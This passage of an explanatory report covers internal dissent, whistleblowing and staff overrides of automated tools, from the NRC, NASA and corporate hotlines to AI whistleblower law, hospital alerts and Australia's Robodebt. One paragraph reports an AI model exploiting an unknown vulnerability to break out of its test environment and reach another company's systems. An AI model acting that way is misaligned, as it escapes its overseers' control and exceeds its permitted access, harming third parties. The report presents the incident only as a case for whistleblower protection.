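On March 6, 2026, the NRC began using much shorter deadlines for handling dissent. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), non-concurrences historically took 59 business days, and the agency now aims for 11 to 15. The goal for differing professional opinions falls from 135 days to between 11 and 21, though the agency had not always met the old goal. A new screening tool ranks each dissent by safety significance, and the more significant ones get more resources. Staff also check whether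 the NRC has already dealt with the same issue.

Congress had asked for something like this in the ADVANCE Act, which directed the agency to keep a dissent's effect on schedules proportionate to the safety issue. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) likewise recommended faster decisions and ways to resolve a dissent without escalating it. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many past cases had not been very significant for safety and that the agency did not want to spend years on them. He said the changes would not make reviews less thorough.

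This has some merit. Reviewers used to handle dissents on top of their normal jobs, and now they will work on nothing else until they finish. Much of the old 75 days for a panel's report may have been waiting time. A fast answer also helps an objector who is right, since the agency corrects its position sooner, and colleagues may resent a non-concurrence less if it delays their document by two weeks instead of twelve.

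But the evidence so far is limited. The NRC tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average. This shows that reviewers can finish quickly, but not that they reach the same conclusions as a slower review would. Neither pilot was a differing professional opinion, the type of case where the new process cuts review time the most. The agency could learn more by giving some old cases to new reviewers, without telling them the outcome, and checking whether they agree with the original panels.

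Dissents often claim that the agency has underestimated a danger. If the person using the screening tool shares the agency's view, such a dissent will look unimportant and get the quickest review. The same could happen to the nurse's complaint about dialysis patients if the hospital screened it using the developer's overall accuracy figure. One remedy would be to let the objector's own estimate of the danger trigger a fuller review. The 2023 rules already asked objectors to rate the safety significance of their issue as high, medium or low.

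Panels also need people who know the subject and did not help form the disputed position, and the NRC now has fewer of them. In Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026), Commissioner Bradley Crowell says the agency lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told ProPublica that the agency's "safety culture is under threat". She was talking about the wider overhaul of nuclear regulation, of which the dissent reform is a small part.

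That overhaul also shows how a dissent can matter after managers have rejected it. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the overhaul, with management's responses. They wanted to know what the agency's own experts had objected to, and did not criticize the new deadlines. They could ask for these documents because the procedures create a written record.

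### NASA after *Columbia*

In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit to check for damage, but managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem and did not obtain the photographs. The shuttle broke up on its return, and all seven crew members died. The investigation board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove it was safe.

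NASA afterwards strengthened the separation between the managers who run a project and the engineers and safety staff who judge its technical risks. It also adopted a formal dissent process in which the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, then present the case together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal as far as the head of the agency. The joint document is a useful addition to the NRC's model because a senior manager can see exactly where the two sides disagree. Harrison's review noted that NASA also had an ombudsman and allowed anonymous dissents, but used only staff surveys to measure how well the process worked.

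In July 2006, dissent over a space shuttle launch clarified the reasons for the decision but did not change it. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded their opposition because foam might again come off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, launched anyway. The two did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The disagreement had established that NASA was mainly risking the vehicle, and the shuttle returned safely.

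Technical doubts did change the plan for Boeing's Starliner capsule, which carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. Several of its thrusters failed on the way. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring the astronauts home safely. NASA's engineers argued about it for weeks, and in August the agency decided to return Starliner empty and bring the astronauts back on a SpaceX craft. Starliner landed without trouble in September. That does not make the decision a mistake, because NASA had judged the risk too uncertain to accept, and a risk can be too high even when an accident is unlikely.

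It is unclear whether the reforms that followed *Columbia* led to this decision. NASA's leaders mentioned the lessons of past accidents when they announced it, but NASA's investigation of the flight, published in February 2026, harshly criticized how people had reached it. The investigation classed the flight as a mishap of the most serious category and criticized the agency's leadership as well as the hardware. Meetings about the astronauts' return had become unprofessional, and some participants told the investigators that others had dismissed views that did not suit the outcome they wanted. The dissenters may have prevailed because the thruster data were alarming and the decision drew wide public attention. A less visible decision, with weaker data, would be a better test of the process.

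### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could send disagreements about policy directly to senior officials. The department's Policy Planning Staff receives each message. The rules call for a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days, and forbid reprisals. The people who answer a dissent often work closely with those who made the policy, because the channel has no independent panel like the NRC's.

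The best-known messages had little visible effect on policy. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, and the Obama administration did not order them. This is weak evidence that the channel fails, because foreign policy questions rarely have answers that experts could check, and a president may have legitimate reasons to reject a well-argued dissent. Famous messages are also a biased sample, because many became famous after being leaked, and diplomats may be more likely to leak a message when the official reply disappoints them.

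Policy can move in the direction dissenters want without their dissent having caused the change. On July 13, 2021, 23 members of the US embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse and to urge the department to speed up the evacuation of Afghans who had worked for the United States. The White House announced evacuation flights the next day, but officials must have been planning them before the message arrived and would almost certainly have announced them without it. The message could only have affected what came later, such as the pace of the flights, and Kabul fell on August 15, before the normal deadline for a reply.

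## When do internal reports and whistleblowing change what an organization does?

If managers reject an objection, the person who made it can still take it to someone outside the chain of command. Most large US companies have a hotline, usually a phone number or website that sends reports to legal or compliance staff. The person can also go outside the company to regulators, prosecutors or the press. These recipients rarely control the system, so the person has to convince them before the report can change anything.

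### Hotline reports and later lawsuits

Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required US public companies to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to report accounting concerns. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 of these companies, using data from the hotline provider NAVEX Global. Only 0.7% of the reports concerned accounting. Human resources problems such as harassment made up 54.9%, questions of business integrity 15.7%, misuse of company assets 11.8% and workplace safety 8.1%.

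Companies that received more internal reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives estimates from an earlier version of the study, which covered just over 900 hotline systems. Companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its hotline more than five in six companies do.

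More reports don't necessarily mean more trouble, because the number of reports depends on both how many problems a company has and what share of them people report. Suppose one company has 100 problems and its staff report 30, while another has 60 and its staff report 45. The second company receives more reports, but only 15 of its problems go unreported, compared with 70 at the first.

The association does not show that hotlines prevented lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines more were also older and more profitable, and among larger companies, those with more hotline use tended to have stronger corporate governance. Well-run companies might face fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. Stubben and Welch controlled for related differences between companies, but managers' willingness to hear bad news is hard to control for. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a company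 could use an early warning to settle quietly with the employee who complained and change nothing else.

### Testing the hotlines

Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested the hotlines of a random sample of 250 large US companies. Over two months, he sent nearly all of the companies four invented inquiries by web form or e-mail, about a possible bribe, delayed invoices, harassment and discrimination. He also checked whether the companies' phone lines and websites worked.

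A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a dead link or an e-mail address that bounced. One hotline described as anonymous accepted messages only from company e-mail accounts. At another company, an employee told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report. Some of the companies with obstacles also had a reporting channel that worked. Once an inquiry got through, more than 90% of companies responded in good time.

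Companies that replied promptly did not always reach the same judgement. In the bribery inquiry, a city council member who might later influence zoning decisions affecting the company had asked to use its parking lot for his child's school. Most companies asked for more information, but 46 gave a definite answer straight away, split about evenly between yes and no. Different company policies may explain some of the split, but all 46 had read the same few sentences, and some of those that approved the request probably should have asked more questions.

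Soltes could not tell whether a report would have changed anything, because his inquiries gave the companies nothing to investigate. On legal advice, he asked about things that had not happened yet, and he never answered the companies' follow-up questions. He also chose large companies, which probably have better hotlines than small ones. He quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, where more than seven hotline calls over two years described the same theft scheme before anyone investigated. The company lost over $100,000, and the manager thought acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

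Neither study covered reports about faulty software. Hotlines mainly exist to catch people who break rules, but the nurse who thinks the hospital's model ranks dialysis patients too low is not accusing anyone. A compliance officer could reasonably find no misconduct and close the case without telling anyone who could correct the model.

### How often do employees expose fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed the fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, more often than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Regulators outside finance and the press each did so in 13%.

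Dyck and colleagues credited only whoever started the process of exposing a fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, who is widely known as the whistleblower. They may have undercounted employees, because some of the journalists and regulators could have had secret tips from them. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, so the 17% is a share of exposed frauds and does not show how likely an employee who knows about a fraud is to report it.

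Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in US health care, much of which the government pays for, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they adjusted for other differences between industries.

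Many people who go to a regulator have already reported the problem to their employer. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. According to several of its earlier annual reports, about four in five award winners who had worked for the company first raised the problem internally. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) does not update that figure, but it lists internal reporting among the factors that can increase an award, which gives claimants a reason to mention it.

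If a company fixes a problem after an internal report, the employee has less reason to go to the SEC, so award winners are mostly people whose internal reports did not work. Their cases therefore don't show that internal reporting usually fails. Award winners are also few. In fiscal 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips and gave awards to 48 people. The four-in-five figure does suggest that successful whistleblowers seldom go to the SEC without first warning their employer.

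### Retaliation

Dyck and colleagues found that the employee stayed anonymous in 45% of the cases that employees exposed. Of the employees whose names were public, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Many said they would not come forward again.

That 82% describes at most about 20 people, and it counts allegations that may never have been tested in court. Some of these people might have lost their jobs anyway, since companies often lay off staff after a big fraud is exposed, but such layoffs are unlikely to explain so high a figure. It is also much worse than what the NRC's dissenters reported for most kinds of reprisal, perhaps because exposing a fraud can ruin a company or send its managers to prison.

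Legal protection may not be enough to persuade employees to report wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned retaliation against employees who report fraud at public companies, yet Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that its protections changed how many frauds employees exposed. Their data ended only about two years after the law passed, so they could have missed a slower effect. Retaliation is also hard to prove. Only about a fifth of the complaints employees filed under the act between 2006 and 2016 ended well for the employee, though some of the others were surely weak.

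### Dangers that break no law

Most of these laws protect people who report rule-breaking. This works fairly well in finance, where there are many rules and most serious misconduct breaks one. Far fewer rules apply to AI. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they were worried about were not yet regulated.

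*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives a recent example. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, US law might not have protected them from dismissal, because running a risky evaluation may not have been illegal.

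The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken the law, but it applies only to government employees. New York has a similar standard for private companies. Some industries have their own protections. California protects hospital staff who report unsafe patient care, which would probably cover the nurse but not a worried engineer at the company that developed the model.

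A danger is harder to judge than a violation. An engineer might think there is a 2% chance that a new model will help someone make a biological weapon, while a colleague with the same test results puts it at 0.1%. No statute can settle their disagreement, and if nothing happens, that outcome is consistent with both estimates. Laws deal with this by protecting an honest warning that turns out to be wrong, as long as the employee's belief was reasonable given the evidence.

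### The law in California, Europe and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to violations of the AI Act. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover the AI industry across the United States.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
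|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection for AI Act reports since August 2, 2026 | A proposal, still not law in mid-September 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only when they report violations of law | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees; the 2026 version adds contractors |
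| What they can report | Specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of the law | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat the purpose of its rules | Substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security, or a violation of the law |
| To whom | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the state Attorney General, federal authorities | The employer, national authorities, the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases | The employer or outside authorities |
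| Belief required | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Reasonable belief |

SB 53, as published by FindLaw, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

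Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also have an anonymous internal channel for the employees responsible for these risks. They must give whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. Every quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, but not share a report with anyone accused in it. An employee therefore finds out if an investigation has stalled, and a manager cannot easily keep a serious warning from the board. Few of the hotlines that Soltes tested promised as much, and many companies will not tell someone who reports a problem what they did about it.

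LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out a gap in the channel. Employees may use it if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but they are protected from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause for the belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company then fired them. The law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify who made a report, which may be easy if only a small safety team has access.

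When employees sue for retaliation, they must first show that their report probably contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule helps employees because employers and former staff often disagree about why someone was dismissed, as they did at OpenAI in 2026.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can submit reports anonymously in any official EU language and receive follow-up questions through a secure inbox. But until August 2026 the directive did not protect people who reported AI Act violations, so early users of the tool had to rely mostly on secrecy.

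The EU's law still depends on reports of breaches, but the duties it imposes are broad. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious threats to public health and safety. An engineer who believes a company is ignoring such a danger can therefore often report it as a breach. This partly solves the problem of lawful dangers, though the engineer needs to know the AI Act well enough to connect the danger to a duty.

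Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The amendment would also stop companies from making employees agree in advance to settle whistleblower disputes in private arbitration. The Great American AI Act, a separate bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower provisions.

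### Too narrow, or a threat to trade secrets?

Critics of SB 53 mainly object that it protects too few people. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy supported an early draft for its broad protections but was disappointed that the final text covered only certain staff and certain threats (quoted in San Francisco Public Press, *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). LawAI notes that it is unclear who counts as responsible for critical safety incidents. The phrase could cover everyone in information security or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide. The law does not protect contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models.

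Another oddity of the 50-person threshold is that a model that seemed certain to kill 40 people would not qualify, while one that posed a material risk of killing 60 might. The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model's bad medical advice killed hundreds of people in different places over a year, an employee who had seen it coming might have no protection under the catastrophic-risk provision. Much of the harm that AI systems do at work is gradual like this, as with the model that underestimated how ill Black patients were.

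The best argument for limiting protection to safety staff, also from LawAI, is that they are well placed to judge the risks, so their reports are likely to be better informed. But the law already requires reasonable cause to believe that there is a danger, which filters out uninformed reports regardless of job title. Under the extra restriction, if a safety engineer and a contractor tested the same model and reported the same fault, only the engineer would be protected from dismissal.

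Even protected employees may doubt how much the protection would help them. According to LawAI, California can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. A lawsuit for damages is a more serious threat, but the employee has to bring it.

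The companies worry instead about leaks. Their training methods and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are very valuable to competitors and foreign governments. To prove that a model is dangerous, an employee may need to hand over test results or internal documents. The company then has to trust the recipient to keep them safe, and a broader law lets more people send them out.

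Since 2016, US federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, so an employee of an AI company could be protected from dismissal but still fear a trade-secret claim. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to confidential reports of danger. The EU's whistleblower directive already treats disclosing a trade secret as lawful if the person meets its conditions for reporting.

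The worry about secrets is a good reason to be careful about who receives reports, but a much weaker reason to limit what employees can report, because a regulator can keep a document about a danger to 40 people as secure as one about a danger to 60. SB 53 exempts whistleblowers' reports from public records requests, and it does not explicitly protect employees who go to the press, even in an emergency. If employees may speak only to the authorities, it matters a great deal whether the authorities can act on their reports.

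### Can the regulator act?

A regulator first has to find the important reports. In fiscal 2025, two people sent about 12,000 of the SEC's 27,000 tips. The regulator then has to understand the important reports, and insiders can help with this. According to ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017), whistleblowers are often most useful after an investigation has begun. In one case from fiscal 2025, a whistleblower identified witnesses and documents, explained complicated transactions to the SEC's staff, and helped the staff prepare subpoenas.

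The SEC can use such help because it employs specialists in financial markets and can impose penalties. California's authorities are less able to act on reports about AI. Whistleblowers' reports of catastrophic risk go to the Attorney General, who, as LawAI explains, has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. Companies send their own incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which has no clear power to make them change anything. Employees may also write to a federal authority, but none has established that these risks fall under its jurisdiction. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the Attorney General's office announced it was hiring an AI expert. This should help the office understand the reports it receives, but it does not add to the office's powers.

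Suppose a company acts on 40% of the sound warnings its staff raise internally. Half of the employees whose warnings it rejects then go to a regulator, which gets the company to act in 20% of those cases. Altogether, 46% of sound warnings lead to action. If better protection persuaded every employee with a rejected warning to go to the regulator, this would rise to 52%. If instead the regulator got the company to act in 60% of cases, it would rise to 58%. Both changes together would raise it to 76%. If the regulator could never get the company to act, the figure would stay at 40% no matter how many employees came forward.

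A capable regulator might also raise the 40%, because managers have more reason to take an internal warning seriously if ignoring it could lead to an investigation. Ganz and Koch cite research in which companies improved their internal reporting policies when regulators took whistleblower protection seriously.

The European Commission has more of the necessary powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, require developers to reduce serious risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A warning to the AI Office can therefore lead to a change in the model if the staff who read it can tell a serious danger from a minor one and act before the harm occurs. The directive normally allows authorities three months, a long time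 in the life of an AI model, just to give feedback on a report.

US senators have considered similar powers in a September 2026 draft bill, described by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, so its final wording would determine whether Californian employees kept their present protections. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to preserve states' rights to regulate and to let the government set binding safety standards. They mentioned whistleblower protections only as one of several other measures that deserved attention. Those priorities are reasonable even from a whistleblower's point of view, because if a dangerous model breached a binding standard, an employee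 could report it as a violation under many existing laws, and the regulator would have grounds to act.

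## What happens when front-line staff disagree with an automated tool?

Most front-line staff who disagree with an automated tool override it by clicking past a warning, changing a number, or doing something other than what it recommends. Very few ever write to a regulator. A large hospital system can record more than two million overrides in six months. Overrides change the system only if someone notices what they have in common and has the power to act on it. In some workplaces, staff have good reason not to override at all.

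### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a scoring tool at its child-welfare hotline, where call screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. The tool uses the county's records on the people involved to score each report from 1 to 20 on how likely the child is to be removed from home or reported again. If the score for predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, the investigation is "mandatory", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

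Some of the scores were wrong because a technical glitch made database queries return zeros for some facts about a family. A family with a long history could look as if it had none, though most of the errors in the scores were small. Using data on 11,802 reports, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that the tool should have displayed and compared them with what the screeners saw and did.

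The screeners used their own judgment when scores were wrong. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score was too low, and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because the social workers who visited these families accepted more than half of those with scores that were too low for services, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners also declined 43% of the investigations that were "mandatory" only because the score was wrong, compared with 34% of all mandatory investigations. The pattern was much weaker for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Perhaps screeners worry more about missing an abused child than about making an unnecessary visit.

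De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with the tool's own corrected score, not with the truth about each family. A screener who ignored the score and read the family's file would have produced much the same results, since the file still contained the right information. The researchers think access to the files was a key reason for the good results. They also point out that these screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and that people hired later might not do as well.

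Staff can correct the effects of a fault without discovering it. A screener can decide that a family needs a visit without knowing that the score is wrong. The tool showed screeners only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have detected the glitch if they had seen the facts behind the score, although they might also have trusted those facts and stopped checking the files.

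The screeners' good judgement would also have made the glitch harder to find. They investigated the highest-risk families at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If the county had checked whether these families were being investigated, it would have found nothing wrong.

### When overrides do harm

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied what happened when merchants at a car parts retailer could override a data-driven tool. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced profit. The merchants beat the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but did worse than the tool on mature and declining ones.

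A likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from, while a merchant may know things about it that are not in the data. With an old product, the tool has years of sales figures and the merchant has less to add.

The merchants' judgement may have been no better for new products. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and staff override 60% of its wrong decisions and 10% of its right ones. They are six times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one, yet in 1,000 cases they correct 60 errors and create 90. If the tool is wrong in 30% of cases, the same staff correct 180 errors and create 70. They correct more errors than they create when the tool's error rate is above about 14%.

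That threshold makes sense only if all errors are equally bad. At the hotline, failing to visit a child in danger is much worse than visiting a family that turns out to be fine, so screeners could reasonably add several unnecessary visits for each endangered child they find.

An average is also a poor measure of rare disasters. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing software that listed a textbook at $23 million, and another failure that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone looking at the prices could have stopped either error. If no such error occurs during an experiment, the results will understate the value of letting staff override the tool. The retailer might do best by letting merchants overrule the tool freely on new products, and on old ones only when its decision looks bizarre.

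Overrides can also introduce prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They found no comparable racial difference in how Allegheny's screeners treated high scores. So a pattern in an organization's overrides may reflect a fault in the tool or in the people using it.

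### What hospitals learn from dismissed alerts

Hospital record systems interrupt doctors and nurses with alerts about drugs, allergies and unfinished paperwork, and staff dismiss most of them. In 2019, Aaron and colleagues found faulty alert rules using the reasons clinicians typed when dismissing alerts. If clinicians write something useful, comments from many individual overrides can together make a case for changing the system.

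Staff often override the tool without giving a useful reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians typed a comment for fewer than 0.5% of them, and 68% of the comments were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". That left about one readable comment per thousand overrides. In 38% of cases, clinicians gave no reason. The reason they chose most often from the menu was "physician approved override", which identifies who allowed the override but not what was wrong with the alert.

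Staff may comment more when an alert concerns a decision they care about. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied a single alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 times out of 1,243 and left 98 comments. Some disagreed with the recommendation or explained that the patient could not tolerate the drug. Others said the decision belonged to another doctor, or that the alert disrupted their work. But the reason users most often picked from the list was that they planned to recheck the patient's blood pressure. That is hardly an objection, so a count of overrides overstates how often staff disagree with a tool.

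*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, analysed about 1,500 kinds of alert that interrupted staff between January and June 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The team then asked a panel of more than thirty people, including nurses, doctors, pharmacists and software analysts, why the most frequently overridden alerts existed and why staff overrode them.

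The panel could explain eight of the 11 alerts, whose override rates had been steady. The worst alert reminded staff to check which medicines a new patient was already taking. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff overrode 99% of them. Pharmacists and doctors share this check, and the alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the record before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert, about suicide risk, relied on old entries, such as depression, in a patient's list of problems instead of the reason for admission. Four of the eight existed mainly to satisfy regulations, so the hospital could not simply switch them off.

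An alert can be useful even if staff override it 99% of the time. Staff acted on the medicines alert about 3,600 times in six months. If each dismissal took five seconds, the hospital spent about seven minutes of staff time for every alert that someone acted on. That time would be well spent if many of those alerts prevented a dangerous drug error, but wasted if staff would have done the check anyway. People who dismiss one alert hundreds of times may also start dismissing others without reading them.

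The other three alerts had suddenly become much more common. One of them warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides of this alert jumped in April 2023, and the panel did not know the alert well enough to say why. A technical group found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Clinical staff and managers at the worst-affected site helped explain the jump. Around that time the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19, so the alert no longer fitted how people worked.

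Mayo used to require whoever proposed a new alert to report on its value within three months. That check would miss an alert that became faulty later because the hospital had changed. The committee in charge of alerts has since added continuous monitoring.

Mayo's method can find alerts that appear too often, but not alerts that fail to appear when a patient needs them, because staff can't override a warning they never saw. The model that ranks dialysis patients too low has the second kind of fault. The doctor who moves her dialysis patients up the list leaves a record of her disagreement, but on a ward where nobody has noticed the problem, staff would appear in the record to agree with the model.

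Staff know some things that they can't express by overriding a tool. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a case study of a child-welfare agency, quotes a supervisor with 12 years' experience who found it "really hard" to get consistent information to put into a data system. Her objection applied to every case, so an override in one case would not have expressed it. Staff at the agency were not hostile to tools in general, and another supervisor regularly went through one with caseworkers to discuss what to do next. A developer would need to hear the first supervisor's objection before building a scoring tool, because adjusting the scores later can't make up for unreliable information.

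### Robodebt

Staff at the hospitals and the hotline could at least correct the case they were handling. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover welfare payments, shows what can happen when an organization corrects individual cases but refuses to correct the rule. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

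Benefits in Australia depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The scheme took a person's income for a longer period, often a year, from tax records and spread it evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would give her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Unless she could prove otherwise, which sometimes required payslips from five years earlier, she would get a bill for benefits she had been entitled to.

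Government staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, with minimal human involvement.

Officials objected to the robodebt scheme before it began. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, proposed it in 2014, and the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, opposed it. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists the warnings. In November 2014 a policy official called the plan "flawed" because the law required a fortnightly assessment. In-house lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and in January 2015 another official strongly advised against the plan. Human Services also had a 2014 analysis showing that just over 95% of debts calculated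 by averaging differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

Human Services officials responded to the objection by rewriting the proposal so that it no longer mentioned averaging, although they still intended to use it. The minister's briefing in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. But the people who passed the proposal upwards took the concern out, and the version that went to a cabinet committee the following month said that the way the government assessed income would stay the same. The committee approved it.

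The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined six people referred by the royal commission. It found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials as they prepared the 2015 submission, and that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. The deputy secretary had objected to averaging in January 2015, so someone who raises a concern early may not keep raising it once the organization has committed itself.

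Front-line staff objected too. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, complained to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff had to ignore evidence that people owed nothing. "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act," she wrote. In February 2017 she emailed the head of the department, who she suspected was being misled about the scheme. The Canberra Times reported that Taylor was one of several public servants who told the inquiry that nobody had taken their concerns seriously. Other staff wrote in anonymous submissions, described by Johnson (2023), that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. Those submissions are weaker evidence than Taylor's emails from the time, because they date from after the scheme's collapse, when it was easier to be certain.

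By then the scheme was sending out 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had dealt with online.

### Correcting the case to protect the rule

People who received a bill could appeal to a tribunal, and some won because tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services applied each ruling only to the person who had appealed, usually by looking for other evidence of their earnings, and kept averaging everyone else's income. Under the government's own rules, Human Services should have referred such rulings to Social Services, which could then have considered appealing to a higher level of the tribunal. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning about them.

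In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department never had it finalized and did not act on it. In 2019 a woman named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court. Government lawyers told Human Services it could either defend averaging and get a ruling, or use other evidence to recalculate her debt to zero and hope the case would end. Human Services chose to recalculate.

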